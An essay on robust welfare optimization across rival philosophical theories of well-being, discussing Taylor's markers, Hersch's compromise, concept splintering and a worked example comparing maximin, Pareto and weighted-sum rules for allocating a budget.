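# Robust welfare optimization and the drift toward a lowest common denominator

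## Rival theories of well-being and the idea of a robust target

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Governments and charities try to raise it without an agreed account of what it consists of. One response, robust welfare optimization, is to choose a target that looks good on every serious account of well-being and pursue it as far as possible. It is an open question whether such a target contains most of what people want from life.

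In *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, Hersch uses the example of a prime minister dividing a national budget to show why the problem of rival theories is hard to escape. Ministers of health and education can each work with a view of their own area, but the prime minister has to compare a hospital ward with a school library, which requires a view of well-being as a whole. If she doesn't know which view is right and simply picks one, she imposes a contested picture of the good life on citizens who reasonably reject it, which Hersch thinks a liberal democracy should normally avoid.

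The planner could also be a machine. Stuart Armstrong works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, he says that anyone who wants such a system to bring about flourishing must define flourishing in a way that holds up across all the strange futures the system could create.

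Taylor (2015), in *The markers of wellbeing*, thinks philosophers are unlikely to settle the debate in the foreseeable future, so waiting for them is impractical. He describes two ways officials have proceeded without agreement. Some choose a theory. The UN's Human Development Index rests on the capabilities approach, which looks at people's real opportunities to do and be things they have reason to value. Others combine varied measures without committing to a theory, as the UK's Office for National Statistics did with the 41 measures it used when Taylor wrote. Taylor objects that the first approach is open to challenge from everyone who rejects the chosen theory, and that the second gives no principled reason for thinking one measure more relevant than another. Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2024), in *Wellbeing public policy needs more theory*, also trace the weak evidence behind well-being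 policy to a lack of theory. A robust target is appealing because it seems to offer a way to take all the theories seriously without choosing one.

### Four theories and one life

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, which is the simplest, longer and more intense pleasures count for more. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, and many count only the desires she would have if she knew all the relevant facts. Desire theory owes much of its standing to welfare economics, since choices are easier to observe than pleasures.

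Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person in their own right, not only because she enjoys or wants them. Neo-Aristotelians hold that well-being consists in developing and exercising characteristic human capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* classifies this view as a kind of objective-list theory. Taylor treats it as separate and adds a fifth theory, on which well-being consists in having a positive attitude to one's own life.

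The number of theories considered affects a robust target, because adding a theory can remove goods from the set that every theory accepts but can never add any.

The theories disagree about a case made famous by the political philosopher John Rawls. A brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options, develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. We can also suppose that counting gives her a mild calm but no great pleasure, and that she has let her friendships lapse. A desire theorist has to say that her life is going very well, provided no neurosis lies behind the desire. A hedonist will call it middling and wonder whether she would enjoy something else more. Her life scores badly on most objective lists because it lacks friendship and the counting gives her no knowledge beyond a tally. A neo-Aristotelian will say that she is wasting a rare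 capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes the case as philosophical "bedrock", meaning that people who have followed the whole argument still disagree about it.

All four theorists could agree that a planner should keep her fed, healthy and out of pain. Their reasons would differ, because health might be part of her good on an objective list theory and merely useful for counting grass on a desire theory, but the planner can act without settling that question. The theorists would agree on little beyond this. The neo-Aristotelian would think that coaxing her back to mathematics helps her, while the desire theorist would think it harms her.

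### How happiness splinters

Rival theories of well-being disagree about the grass-counter, but they largely agree about most lives. Slate Star Codex's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares a millionaire with a loving family to a prisoner in chronic pain. Everyone can say who is happier, whatever they think happiness is. Agreement weakens when the comparison is closer. Alexander reports, for example, that countries rank differently on different plausible measures of happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and Latin American countries come first when they ask about positive emotion. Australia does very well on measures of depression, and African countries lead on how meaningful people find their lives.

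When this goes further, Armstrong calls it splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, starts from the claim that human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of correlated features. A concept splinters when those features stop occurring together and the label no longer fits well. The primer's example is death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. That was easy to check and went along with everything else that mattered, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Surgeons then learned to stop a heart and have the patient up and about the next day, so a police AI trained on the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

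Happiness is a bundle of the same kind, and Armstrong uses it as an example. The word covers a pleasant inner state, a readiness to smile, a tendency to answer "I am happy" in surveys, and certain chemicals in the brain. It also covers things nobody bothers to mention, such as the presence of a living person whose experience continues from one day to the next. Some cases are easy to judge when these features separate. Someone with frozen facial muscles can clearly be happy without smiling, and most people would not call a program happy if all it did was print "I am happy" forever. Someone who can no longer form new memories is a harder case. Misjudging that case does little harm if we are only describing the person, but if happiness is a planner's goal, ruling that the person lacks true happiness leaves the planner free to sacrifice whatever happiness they do have.

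In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives a toy example in which designers reward an AI system on images of faces. Every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad", so a reward for smiles can't be distinguished from a reward for the word. The system then gains the ability to change the text and can produce unsmiling faces marked "happy", but the original images don't show which feature the reward was for. Taylor makes a similar point about public policy. If frequent smiling correlated with well-being but did not cause it, a government could sensibly use smiles as a measure of well-being, but it would be foolish to hand out drugs that make people smile involuntarily.

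Optimization does the damage in both cases. Someone who pushes hard on one feature looks for the cheapest way to raise it, and the cheapest way need not bring the other features along. Armstrong has proposed a measure of how far a goal has splintered. List the candidate readings *r* of the goal and give each a weight *f(r)*. Let *m(r)* be the best expected score that any course of action can reach on reading *r*. Then compute

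Σ *f(r)* · *m(r)* − *m*(Σ *f(r)* · *r*).

The left-hand term is the weighted average of the best scores achievable by pursuing each reading alone. The right-hand term is the best score a single course of action can achieve on the weighted mixture. Suppose the two readings are smiles and survey answers, weighted equally. If the best available action is to treat people kindly, and it scores 9 on both, then both terms are 9 and the gap is zero. Suppose the planner then gains a drug that scores 100 on smiles and 0 on answers, and a way to hack the survey that scores 0 on smiles and 100 on answers. Each reading alone can now reach 100, but the mixture can reach only 50. The gap grows to 50 because the planner has better tools, even though its goal hasn't changed.

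A splintered concept needs extending, and there may be more than one way to do it. Armstrong observes that some concepts have a single successor and others have several. The old notion of temperature, for example, has one successor in physics and another in the study of how warm things feel. Happiness also seems to have several. Pleasant feeling, satisfaction with one's life and the fulfilment of one's aims could each succeed it, and these are close to what the rival theorists of well-being defend. On this reading, the theories are in good part competing proposals about which of these to follow when they no longer coincide.

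Alexander gives two pictures of how far the strands separate. In one, they are like grip strength and arm strength. The person with the strongest arm does not have the strongest grip, but still has a very good one. If theories of well-being are like that, a planner who backs the wrong theory loses something, but not much. In the other, they are like train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, several of which share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the region. He thinks moral systems look more like the trains. A universe converted into nervous tissue in permanent euphoria might be ideal for one kind of utilitarian, but a religious believer would consider it an abomination.

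Alexander thinks this is a problem only for people who, like him, believe that morality depends on our conception of it. A planner who believes in moral facts but does not know what they are seems to face much the same difficulty in practice, because she too can trust her target only where the rival theories agree.

Armstrong is more hopeful about leaving that stretch. He points to the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, where people widened a moral concept well beyond what its drafters intended and, in his view, did so successfully. So a value does not have to shrink just because it splinters when conditions change. Any pressure to shrink has to come from how the planner handles the disagreement.

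### Three meanings of "robust"

There are several ways to handle disagreement between theories of well-being, and at least three of them are called "robust". Suppose a prime minister is deciding whether to fund an orchestra.

She might adopt a core-only target. This gives weight only to the shared core, meaning the goods that all the theories accept as good for a person, whether as ends or as means. The orchestra then matters only so far as it serves something in the core, and musical achievement has no weight in its own right.

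She might instead follow the Pareto rule and make a change only if no theory ranks the result as worse and at least one ranks it as better. Every good on each theory's list still counts under this rule, which restricts only the changes she may make from her starting point. A good that only one theory recognizes can therefore decide the matter when the other theories rank the options equally. If the money for the orchestra has to come from a clinic, however, at least one theory will probably rank the result as worse, which would rule out the change.

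Or she might use maximin across theories. She scores each possible budget by every theory and picks the budget whose lowest score is highest. Musical achievement can count here too, through the scores of any theory that values it. Unlike the Pareto rule, maximin requires her to judge whether a score on one theory is lower than a score on another.

These are different instructions, though they are easy to confuse because each seems to respect every theory at once. We can't yet conclude anything about maximin from an argument that a core-only target neglects the orchestra.

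### The lowest-common-denominator charge

Critics object that robust targets shrink to survival, health and basic resources. Theorists of well-being disagree about what is good in itself, so they tend to agree only on what a person needs for almost any kind of life, which is roughly how Rawls described his primary goods. Richer goods such as achievement, knowledge, deep friendship and intense enjoyment drop out because only some theories value them for their own sake. A planner who optimizes what remains has no reason to protect these goods, and may sacrifice them for slightly better health or slightly longer life.

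Hersch nearly makes this charge. He criticizes a proposal by the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius that policy should defer to people's own values about their welfare. He argues that if policy-makers confine themselves to matters on which all the major theories agree, the proposal adds nothing, because any one of the theories would lead to the same verdict. This complaint about redundancy seems to me to overlook one effect of restricting policy to points of agreement.

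A planner who follows a single theory will pursue values beyond the core on which the theories agree, whereas a planner with a core-only target must stop there. Hersch reports health, enjoyment and freedom from suffering as examples of agreed values. Enjoyment is missing from the list in the charge, so even the contents of the core are open to dispute.

To confirm the charge, someone would have to compare the theories and find that only the necessities survive. They would also have to show that people under a robust planner end up with less achievement, knowledge, friendship or intense enjoyment than they would have had under a planner who followed one reasonable theory. Showing that the target omits one of these goods doesn't establish that people would have less of it. Healthy people with money and free time make friends without a planner's help, so a target that leaves friendship out may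 do it no harm.

The charge would fail if some of the richer goods belonged to the shared core, perhaps because hedonists and desire theorists want them as means, and if they stayed there even when the planner optimized hard and more efficient means became available. As a claim about robust targets in general, it would also fail if the Pareto rule or maximin preserved richer goods that a core-only target drops. The charge might also hold for a very powerful optimizer but not for an ordinary ministry, whose tools are too weak to make health and friendship diverge much.

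## Finding what the theories agree on

Theorists who disagree about whether health is good in itself can still agree that a planner should promote it, because healthy people tend to be happier and to get more of what they want. Taylor thinks there are several goods like this and has a procedure for finding them. If the procedure turns up only food, medicine and money, the lowest-common-denominator objection looks strong.

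### Nine markers

Taylor looks for agreement only among mainstream theories of well-being, because he thinks there are few things, if any, that every theory ever proposed would agree on. He counts a theory as mainstream if many people hold it, even if many others reject it, and if it has been around long enough for academics to test it in debate. He finds five: hedonism, life-satisfaction theory (on which well-being is a positive attitude to one's own life), desire theory, objective-list theory and neo-Aristotelian theory. He doesn't list the capabilities approach separately because its best-known version closely resembles an objective list.

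He then defines a marker of well-being as something that, on every mainstream theory, constitutes well-being, reliably produces it or reliably indicates it. The theories can differ on which of these roles it plays. Friendship, for example, can be part of well-being on one theory and only a cause of it on another.

"Reliable" means the link holds most of the time and in a variety of settings. Taylor would exclude a candidate if the link generally failed in any setting relevant to public policy. The link also has to hold for individuals, which rules out GDP. Richer countries may well be happier, but a high national GDP does little for a particular citizen unless it reaches her as income or health care. Most markers are also only "pro tanto", meaning they count for something but don't settle how well a life is going, since someone with close friends, for example, may be in constant pain.

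Taylor judges candidates by three criteria:

1. How strong is the case, on each mainstream theory, for calling the candidate constitutive, productive or indicative? Other things equal, a candidate does better if more theorists regard it as constitutive.
2. How well does it fit what ordinary people take well-being to involve? The public has to be able to recognize the result as a measure of well-being.
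3. Do empirical studies find that it correlates with markers already on the list?

Since the third criterion needs an existing list, he works in rounds. He uses the first two criteria to admit happiness and health, then uses the evidence on correlations to add life satisfaction, success in realizing one's central goals, supportive relationships and personal development. In the last round he gives less weight to ordinary opinion and more to correlations, and adds leisure, adequate income and rewarding employment. He calls the list provisional and mentions autonomy and self-respect as possible additions.

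The table sorts the theorists by how they regard each marker. As in Taylor's work, a marker counts as constitutive if it is a necessary condition of well-being. For example, the neo-Aristotelian Richard Kraut holds that nothing is good for a person in itself unless she takes pleasure in it.

| Marker | Round | Constitutive for | Only productive or indicative for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 1 | Hedonists; some objective-list theorists and neo-Aristotelians | Desire and life-satisfaction theorists; other objective-list theorists and neo-Aristotelians |
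| Health | 1 | Many objective-list theorists; neo-Aristotelians | Hedonists; desire and life-satisfaction theorists; other objective-list theorists |
| Life satisfaction | 2 | Life-satisfaction theorists | Generally, everyone else |
| Success in central goals | 2 | Desire theorists; some objective-list theorists | Hedonists; life-satisfaction theorists; neo-Aristotelians; other objective-list theorists |
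| Supportive relationships | 2 | Some objective-list theorists and neo-Aristotelians | Hedonists; desire and life-satisfaction theorists; other objective-list theorists and neo-Aristotelians |
| Personal development | 2 | Neo-Aristotelians; some objective-list theorists | Hedonists; desire and life-satisfaction theorists; other objective-list theorists |
| Leisure | 3 | Some objective-list theorists | Everyone else |
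| Adequate income or resources | 3 | Nobody | Everyone |
| Rewarding employment | 3 | Nobody | Everyone |

The later rounds are less secure than the first, because two things that each correlate with a third may not correlate with each other. Suppose leisure correlates positively with happiness, and happiness with the development of human capacities. This guarantees a positive correlation between leisure and development only if the squares of the two correlations add up to more than 1. Two correlations of 0.5 fall well short of that, and are compatible with a correlation of −0.5 between leisure and development, in which case the people with the most free time would tend to develop themselves least. Taylor doesn't rely on correlations alone, since each candidate must also satisfy the first criterion. For leisure, though, he argues mainly from pleasure and desire, and a neo-Aristotelian could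 reasonably ask for further argument.

### What the theorists share

No marker counts as part of welfare itself for all five groups. Happiness comes closest, but desire theorists value it only because people want it or because it tends to come with getting what they want.

Hedonists and desire theorists each count only one kind of thing as good in itself, and they name different things. A planner who consults both therefore can't find a kind of thing that is good in itself on every theory, however long the list of candidates. At most, the theories can agree on particular episodes. Hedonists might count a woman's evening with a friend as good because it was pleasant, and desire theorists might count it as good because she wanted it.

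Agreement on markers is much wider. Two of them, health (which for Taylor includes adequate nutrition) and adequate income, are the necessities that critics expect to find, but the others go beyond necessities. Personal development, for example, covers knowledge, courage, leadership, the appreciation of art and skill at sport. If a planner may count means as well as ends, the lowest-common-denominator charge is wrong about which kinds of goods the theorists can agree on.

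The theories may agree on only part of each kind. Taylor calls a relationship "supportive" if the person benefits from it, for example through companionship or comfort in hard times, and he includes relationships with neighbours and colleagues. If a woman spends two years nursing a dying friend, an objective-list theorist might think this the best friendship of the woman's life, but a hedonist who adds up the pleasure and pain may see little value in it. Both would support a policy that helped lonely people meet their neighbours. Likewise, a hedonist will support schooling that makes people happier as adults but won't value knowledge that has no such effect.

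The markers also go with well-being for most people, but not all. Rawls's grass-counter succeeds at her central goal but does badly on relationships and personal development. A desire theorist can accept that friends help most people get what they want, yet deny that this woman would be better off if she had friends. Taylor allows for such cases. He advises policy-makers to work out why a marker usually goes with well-being, and to take special care where that reason may not apply.

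### What "happiness" can hide

Some of the theories' agreement may be only about the word "happiness". Taylor notes that people use it to mean well-being itself, satisfaction with one's life, or a positive emotional state. He uses it in the emotional sense and lists life satisfaction separately. He also reports evidence that income correlates with happiness mainly at low incomes, while its correlation with life satisfaction remains stronger among the well-off. A planner who treated happiness and life satisfaction as the same could therefore misjudge a tax cut for comfortable households.

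Even the narrower sense of happiness is broad. Some philosophers understand it as a balance of pleasure over pain, and others as emotional states deeper than passing pleasures. Some psychologists are wary of adding positive and negative feelings together. If a city can fund either depression treatment or a summer of free concerts, everyone can agree that it should promote happiness and still disagree about which to choose.

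Researchers sometimes choose a less precise word on purpose. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) quotes the economist John Helliwell, who uses "happiness" and "subjective well-being" interchangeably. He admits that the longer term is more precise but says it lacks the "convening power" of "happiness". That is a sensible reason to use "happiness" in a conference title, but it is a drawback for a planner, because people can come together under the word without agreeing on what it means, and they still have to settle that disagreement later.

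The same thing happens with success in one's central goals. One existing questionnaire asks people whether they agree that they have got the important things they want in life, so it measures what they believe. As *The Elements of Well-Being* points out, people can feel satisfied with their lives while deluded about whether they have the good friends, knowledge or creative success they wanted. Many desire theorists care about whether people actually have these things, so they would accept the questionnaire only as a rough guide.

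A planner can test a broad label such as "happiness" by replacing it with each of its more exact meanings and asking the theorists again. They would probably still accept happiness as a marker of welfare on most of those meanings, but they wouldn't accept it as a single quantity for a planner to maximize.

### Whose theory counts

The list also depends on which theories are included. If a planner drops hedonism, desire theory and life-satisfaction theory, she is left with objective-list theorists and neo-Aristotelians. Many of them regard health, close relationships and knowledge as good in themselves, so agreement on what constitutes well-being is no longer nearly empty. If she drops those two groups instead, all nine markers stay, but none of the remaining theorists thinks that friendship or knowledge matters for its own sake.

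Adding theories can shrink the set of goods they all accept. An ascetic who believed that comfort corrupts people would remove leisure and perhaps happiness. Hersch considers an extreme case, the welfare nihilist, who thinks that nothing is good or bad for anyone. He excludes this view because no theory of well-being has anything in common with it, so including it would leave a planner with nothing to promote. The exclusion is sensible, but it means that a planner can't find a target by agreement alone, because she first has to decide which disagreements to ignore.

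Popularity is one guide. The 2020 PhilPapers survey, which asked professional philosophers for their views on a hundred questions, included one on well-being. Roughly 970 people answered it:

| View of well-being | Accept or lean toward it | Choose it and no other listed view |
|---|---|---|
| Objective list | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| Desire satisfaction | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| Hedonism or experientialism | 12.7% | 10.1% |
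| Other | 20.1% | – |

The percentages in the first column add up to more than 100 because respondents could endorse several views. Objective-list theory is the most popular by a clear margin, but almost half of the respondents didn't endorse it. About one philosopher in eight endorses even the least popular of the three named views, which seems too many for a planner to dismiss it as eccentric.

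The figures are a limited guide to expert opinion. Only 23% of the philosophers contacted completed the survey, and the organizers put the well-being question to a random sixth of them, so most of the answers came from people who chose to do extra questions. The organizers also didn't offer life-satisfaction theory or neo-Aristotelian theory as separate answers. Governments also consult experts other than philosophers. Taylor observes that classical economics assumes a desire theory with no filter on which desires count, so most people in a finance ministry might well favor a different theory.

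### From measuring to targeting

Taylor designed his list to measure well-being, and he uses the case of smile-inducing drugs to warn against targeting a marker that is only an indicator. Hersch distrusts all indicators for a related reason. If nobody claims that an indicator has a causal link to well-being, there is no reason to expect the correlation to last once policy-makers act on it.

Smiling is an easy case because nobody thinks it constitutes well-being. Life satisfaction is harder because it constitutes well-being on one theory and is mainly an indicator of it on the other four. Suppose a government raises satisfaction by persuading people to expect less from life. Some life-satisfaction theorists would count this as a gain, though others would first ask whether the new attitude was authentic. Most of the other theorists would think the government had raised the indicator without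 improving well-being.

A planner who wants a target should therefore remove any marker that some mainstream theorists accept only as an indicator. The shared core that remains includes health, supportive relationships, personal development, adequate resources and rewarding employment. Leisure stays too if neo-Aristotelians can be persuaded that it gives people room to develop. Life satisfaction drops out, but happiness probably stays, because people want it and, as Taylor notes, there is evidence that it improves health.

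Success in one's central goals may not belong in the core. Taylor thinks neo-Aristotelians would see it as a sign that someone has developed her capacities, since capable people tend to reach their goals. They could reply that working toward a difficult goal also develops those capacities, so the work would help produce well-being. But this reply supports including the effort more than the success. Achievement therefore has a weaker place in the core than friendship or knowledge, though critics usually group the three together.

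The shared core still doesn't tell a planner how to choose between the goods in it. The prime minister who has to choose between a hospital ward and a school library will find both health and personal development on the list, but no weights for them. Taylor accepts some loss of detail in exchange for wide agreement.

### Asking people what they value

A planner could instead look for agreement between her policy and the views of the people it affects. Haybron and Tiberius (2012) defend a version of this idea, which they call pragmatic subjectivism, in *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy*. They argue that, out of respect for persons, policy-makers must not assume any theory of well-being, even a subjective one. On their view, policy should promote what its intended beneficiaries see as good for them, such as pleasure if they are hedonists or excellence if they are Aristotelians.

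This view is based on a person's "welfare values", the values she regards as bearing on her own well-being. These are narrower than her values in general, which might include justice in a distant country, and deeper than her preferences, which may be passing or ill-considered. The grass-counter presumably values counting grass, so a pragmatic subjectivist would let her continue. A musician who values musical achievement could expect help with that. Richer goods can therefore stay in the optimization target without agreement among theorists, so long as the people concerned value them.

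Hersch thinks the proposal is redundant where the major theories agree and fails where they disagree, which is where it would be useful. He finds two gaps there.

Policy-makers need a way to tell welfare values from other values. A mother may care more about her daughter's education than about anything else, but that doesn't settle whether the education is part of her own good or something she values purely for her daughter's sake. Hersch reports that Haybron and Tiberius set such questions aside as practical matters for later. He thinks the questions can't wait, because any answer seems to require a view of what well-being is.

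The other gap concerns mistakes. Haybron and Tiberius accept that people can be wrong about what is good for them, but think people tend not to be radically wrong. Hersch asks how anyone could know this without a standard to compare people's values with. If a planner thinks a patient who values avoiding medical treatment is mistaken, she is relying on some theory of well-being. If she thinks no such value could ever be mistaken, she has adopted a subjective theory, which pragmatic subjectivism was meant to avoid.

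Hersch makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who takes people's choices as evidence of what benefits them when those people are well informed, competent to judge and looking after their own interests. Other measures are reliable under their own conditions, and the measures can conflict. In a study of colonoscopies by Redelmeier and Kahneman, for example, patients' ratings of their pain during the procedure differed from how they remembered it afterward. Without a theory of well-being, a hospital has no principled way to decide whether to reduce the pain patients feel or the pain they remember.

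Pragmatic subjectivists can partly answer the worry that people make mistakes. A doctor may respect a patient's refusal of treatment because she thinks the decision isn't hers to make, even if she doesn't believe the refusal is good for the patient. If a planner defers to people's values out of the same respect, she doesn't have to show that people are usually right. But this gives her only a theory of what she may do to people. She still lacks a theory of what makes their lives go well, and she still has to work out which of their values concern their own welfare.

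### Hersch's compromise

Hersch concludes that policy-makers need theories of well-being, and tries to draw on all of them at once. He separates the "hard core" of each theory, which its defenders won't give up, from the details they adjust to deal with counterexamples. This distinction comes from Imre Lakatos's account of how scientists protect their central theories from conflicting evidence.

Hersch illustrates the method with three friends choosing a sport to watch. Amy likes basketball because it has a ball, Ben likes tennis because there is no physical contact, and Casey likes relay racing because it is a team event. They can agree on volleyball. In the same way, Hersch takes one requirement from each of three families of theories:

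- **Experience**, from hedonism and other mental-state theories: only a person's experiences can be constituents of her welfare.
- **Endorsement**, from desire theories: only states that she endorses can be.
- **Existence**, from objective-list theories: only things that actually occur can be.

Together, these give what Hersch calls endorsed veridical experiences, which are experiences that are of real things and that the person approves of. He claims only that they are a reasonable basis for policy, not that they are what well-being really is.

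Requiring all three conditions rules out many apparent benefits. A scientist whose work leads to a cure she never hears about gains nothing from it, because it never enters her experience. Someone who takes comfort in a friend's loyalty gains nothing if the friend is secretly betraying him. A gifted child gains nothing from piano lessons while she disapproves of them, although Hersch admits that adults don't usually think about children's welfare this way.

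The existence requirement also rules out the pleasures of Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people any experiences they wanted while cutting them off from the world. In the PhilPapers survey, 76.9% of respondents said they wouldn't enter the machine and 13.3% said they would. The compromise therefore conflicts with strict hedonism here but matches the view of most philosophers.

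A real friendship that someone enjoys and endorses meets all three conditions, and so can knowledge, achievement and intense pleasure. Health and income matter mainly because they make such experiences possible. This is almost the reverse of what we would expect if the lowest-common-denominator objection were right and only necessities remained. Richer goods do remain, but only when the person knows about them and approves of them.

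The compromise also allows things that some of the theorists would reject. The experience requirement doesn't specify what kind of experience is good, so a painful pilgrimage can qualify if the pilgrim endorses it, even though a hedonist would count the pain against it. The grass-counter easily qualifies because she really is counting grass, is aware of it, and wants to do it more than anything else.

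Objective-list theorists have the most reason to object, since the existence requirement ensures only that what a person desires is real. Hersch looked for a stronger requirement. He rejected requiring that welfare consist of objective goods because this begs the question of which goods those are, and he rejected requiring human excellence because this leaves out list theorists who don't think excellence is what matters. The requirement he settled on is so weak that objective-list theory, which has the most support among philosophers, contributes least to the compromise. Hersch says the result differs little in substance from an existing view, on which a person benefits when something she desires happens and she is aware of it.

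### Agreeing for different reasons

Taylor's markers raise a further problem, because the theorists who accept them do so for different reasons. Under the Pareto principle, which welfare economists usually accept, one option is better for society than another if everyone prefers it. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that the principle doesn't distinguish people who share their reasons from people who agree only on the verdict. He calls the second kind of agreement spurious unanimity and argues that it shouldn't bind society in the same way.

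An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. At least one of them is wrong, and would presumably withdraw its consent if it knew the truth. A planner who started the war because both sides wanted it would be relying on a mistake.

Agreement about friendship is usually sounder than this. A hedonist supports a policy that promotes friendship because friends make people happy, and an objective-list theorist supports it because friendship is good in itself. They disagree about values, but the objective-list theorist can accept everything the hedonist believes about the effects of friendship, so the policy can make sense to both without either being wrong about the facts.

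Other cases are more like the war example. Suppose a hedonist and an objective-list theorist both support a demanding new school curriculum. The hedonist expects it to make the pupils happier. The objective-list theorist expects it to make them more anxious but thinks the knowledge is worth it. They can't both be right about the pupils, and if the objective-list theorist is right, the hedonist should oppose the curriculum.

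A planner can ask each theorist which facts her support depends on, then check whether the others accept those facts. Even if they all do, a hedonist will support friendship only as long as it remains a good way to make people happy.

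## Choosing a rule for combining the theories

A planner who knows which goods the theorists accept still has to decide how much to spend on each, and what to do about goods that only some of them value. She needs a rule that turns several theories' rankings into one choice. Besides the core-only target, the Pareto rule and maximin, she could use a weighted sum. She would score each option by every theory, multiply each score by her credence in that theory (how likely she thinks it is to be right), and add the results. Whether she neglects the richer goods depends on the rule she chooses.

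### Twelve units to divide

This example is an invention for illustration and doesn't come from the literature. A planner has 12 units of money. She can spend them on a shared core *c* (health, food and basic income) or on three richer goods: achievement (*r*₁), knowledge (*r*₂) and intense enjoyment (*r*₃). She takes three theories seriously. Each counts the core and one richer good, and gives the other two no weight. Theory *i* scores a plan at

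√*c* + √*rᵢ*.

The square roots mean that the first unit spent on a good does more than the tenth. Real theories of well-being are messier, but what matters here is that these theories agree about the core and disagree about everything else.

With a core-only target, the planner puts all 12 units into the core, and every theory gives the plan √12, or about 3.46.

With maximin, she chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest. The three theories have the same form, so she should give each richer good the same amount *r*, which leaves 12 − 3*r* for the core. The common score √(12 − 3*r*) + √*r* is highest at *r* = 1. The core then gets 9 units, and the plan scores 3 + 1 = 4 under every theory.

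An equally weighted sum leads to the same plan. The core gets much more money because spending on it raises all three scores, while spending on knowledge raises only one, but the first unit of knowledge is still worth buying.

So the core-only plan is worse on every theory, even though the planner adopted that target to respect all of them. Her mistake was to remove the richer goods one at a time. She dropped achievement because two of the three theories give it no weight, and then dropped knowledge and enjoyment for the same reason, although no theory supports dropping all three.

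If her credences are unequal, the richer goods get unequal shares. The table gives the main plans, with scores rounded to two decimal places.

| How the planner chooses | Core | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | *r*₃ | Scores on theories 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core-only target | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.46, 3.46, 3.46 |
| Maximin, or equal weights | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00, 4.00, 4.00 |
| Weights of 50%, 25% and 25% | 8.73 | 2.18 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 4.43, 3.69, 3.69 |
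| Theory 1 alone | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.90, 2.45, 2.45 |

There is a general limit on the core's share. With weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ that add up to 1, the best plan sets each *rᵢ* at *wᵢ*² times *c*, which gives

*c* = 12 / (1 + *w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃²).

The squares of the weights add up to at least 1/3, when the weights are equal, and at most 1, when one theory has all the weight. The core therefore gets between 6 and 9 units. Because every good has diminishing returns, any plan that can't be improved on one theory without a loss on another is the best plan for some set of weights. So if a plan gives the core more than 9 units, some other plan is better on at least one theory and worse on none.

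The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake, following one theory alone. If the planner follows theory 1 and theory 2 is true, people get 2.45, compared with 3.46 under the core-only plan. The core-only plan does protect people against choosing the wrong theory, but the plan with 9 units in the core protects them better.

### Where the Pareto rule stops

Suppose the planner starts with the plan in the last row, with 6 units in the core and 6 in achievement. No other plan scores as high on theory 1, so any change lowers that score and the Pareto rule forbids it. Moving to the plan with 9 units in the core would raise the other two scores from 2.45 to 4 and lower the theory 1 score by only 0.90, but the rule ignores the size of the gains and losses.

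If she inherits the core-only plan instead, the rule lets her move straight to the better plan, because that raises all three scores. It doesn't let her move money into knowledge alone, since that would lower the scores on theories 1 and 3.

A planner who follows the Pareto rule keeps her starting allocation until she finds a package of changes that is an improvement under every theory, so she doesn't drift toward necessities. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on historical accident, and people whose favorite goods have never been funded could reasonably object.

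### When maximin does collapse

If the planner adds a fourth, austere theory on which only the core matters, a plan's score on that theory is √*c*. Each of the other three scores is √*c* plus an amount that is never negative, so the austere score is always the lowest or tied for lowest. Under maximin, the planner can raise that score only by spending more on the core, so she goes back to putting all 12 units there. This one theory is enough to remove every richer good, even if she thinks it very unlikely to be right, because maximin doesn't weight theories by credence.

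With an equally weighted sum of the four theories, the planner moves in the same direction but not nearly as far. The core gets about 10.1 units and each richer good about 0.63.

The collapse under maximin also depends on how she scales the scores. Suppose she divides each theory's score by the best score any plan could reach on it, which is 3.46 for the austere theory and 4.90 for each of the others. The core-only plan then scores 1 on the austere theory and 0.71 on the other three, so those three now have the lowest score. Under maximin she returns to 9 units for the core and 1 for each richer good, which scores 0.87 on the austere theory and 0.82 on the others.

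She could get the same result by adding 1 to every score on the austere theory. The plans would keep the same ranking on that theory, but her choice would change. The richer goods disappeared because the austere theory's numbers happened to be low, and we have no obvious reason to think low numbers mean low well-being.

Maximin can also remove a good that one theory counts as harmful. Suppose the planner divides 12 units between the core and intense enjoyment, *r*. One theory scores a plan at √*c* + *r*, and an ascetic theory scores it at √*c* − *r*. The ascetic score is lower whenever she allocates any units to enjoyment, so maximin sets *r* at zero.

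If she has 60% credence in the theory that favors enjoyment and 40% in the ascetic theory, the weighted sum is √*c* + 0.2*r*. It is highest when *c* = 6.25 and *r* = 5.75, so nearly half of the money goes to enjoyment.

The weighted sum doesn't obviously give the better answer here. Compared with spending everything on the core, it raises the weighted score only from 3.46 to 3.65, while lowering the ascetic score from 3.46 to −3.25. If her credence in the favorable theory drops below about 57%, the weighted sum, like maximin, gives enjoyment nothing. Maximin's result also depends on how the scores are scaled. If each score is divided by the theory's own best (12.25 and 3.46), maximin gives enjoyment about 1.8 units.

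### Comparing scores between theories

Both rules require the planner to compare scores across theories, but the comparisons differ. With maximin, she has to know whether people are worse off by one theory's standard than by another's. With a weighted sum, she has to know how a gain on one theory compares with a gain on another, but she can ignore levels because adding a constant to a theory's scores never changes her choice.

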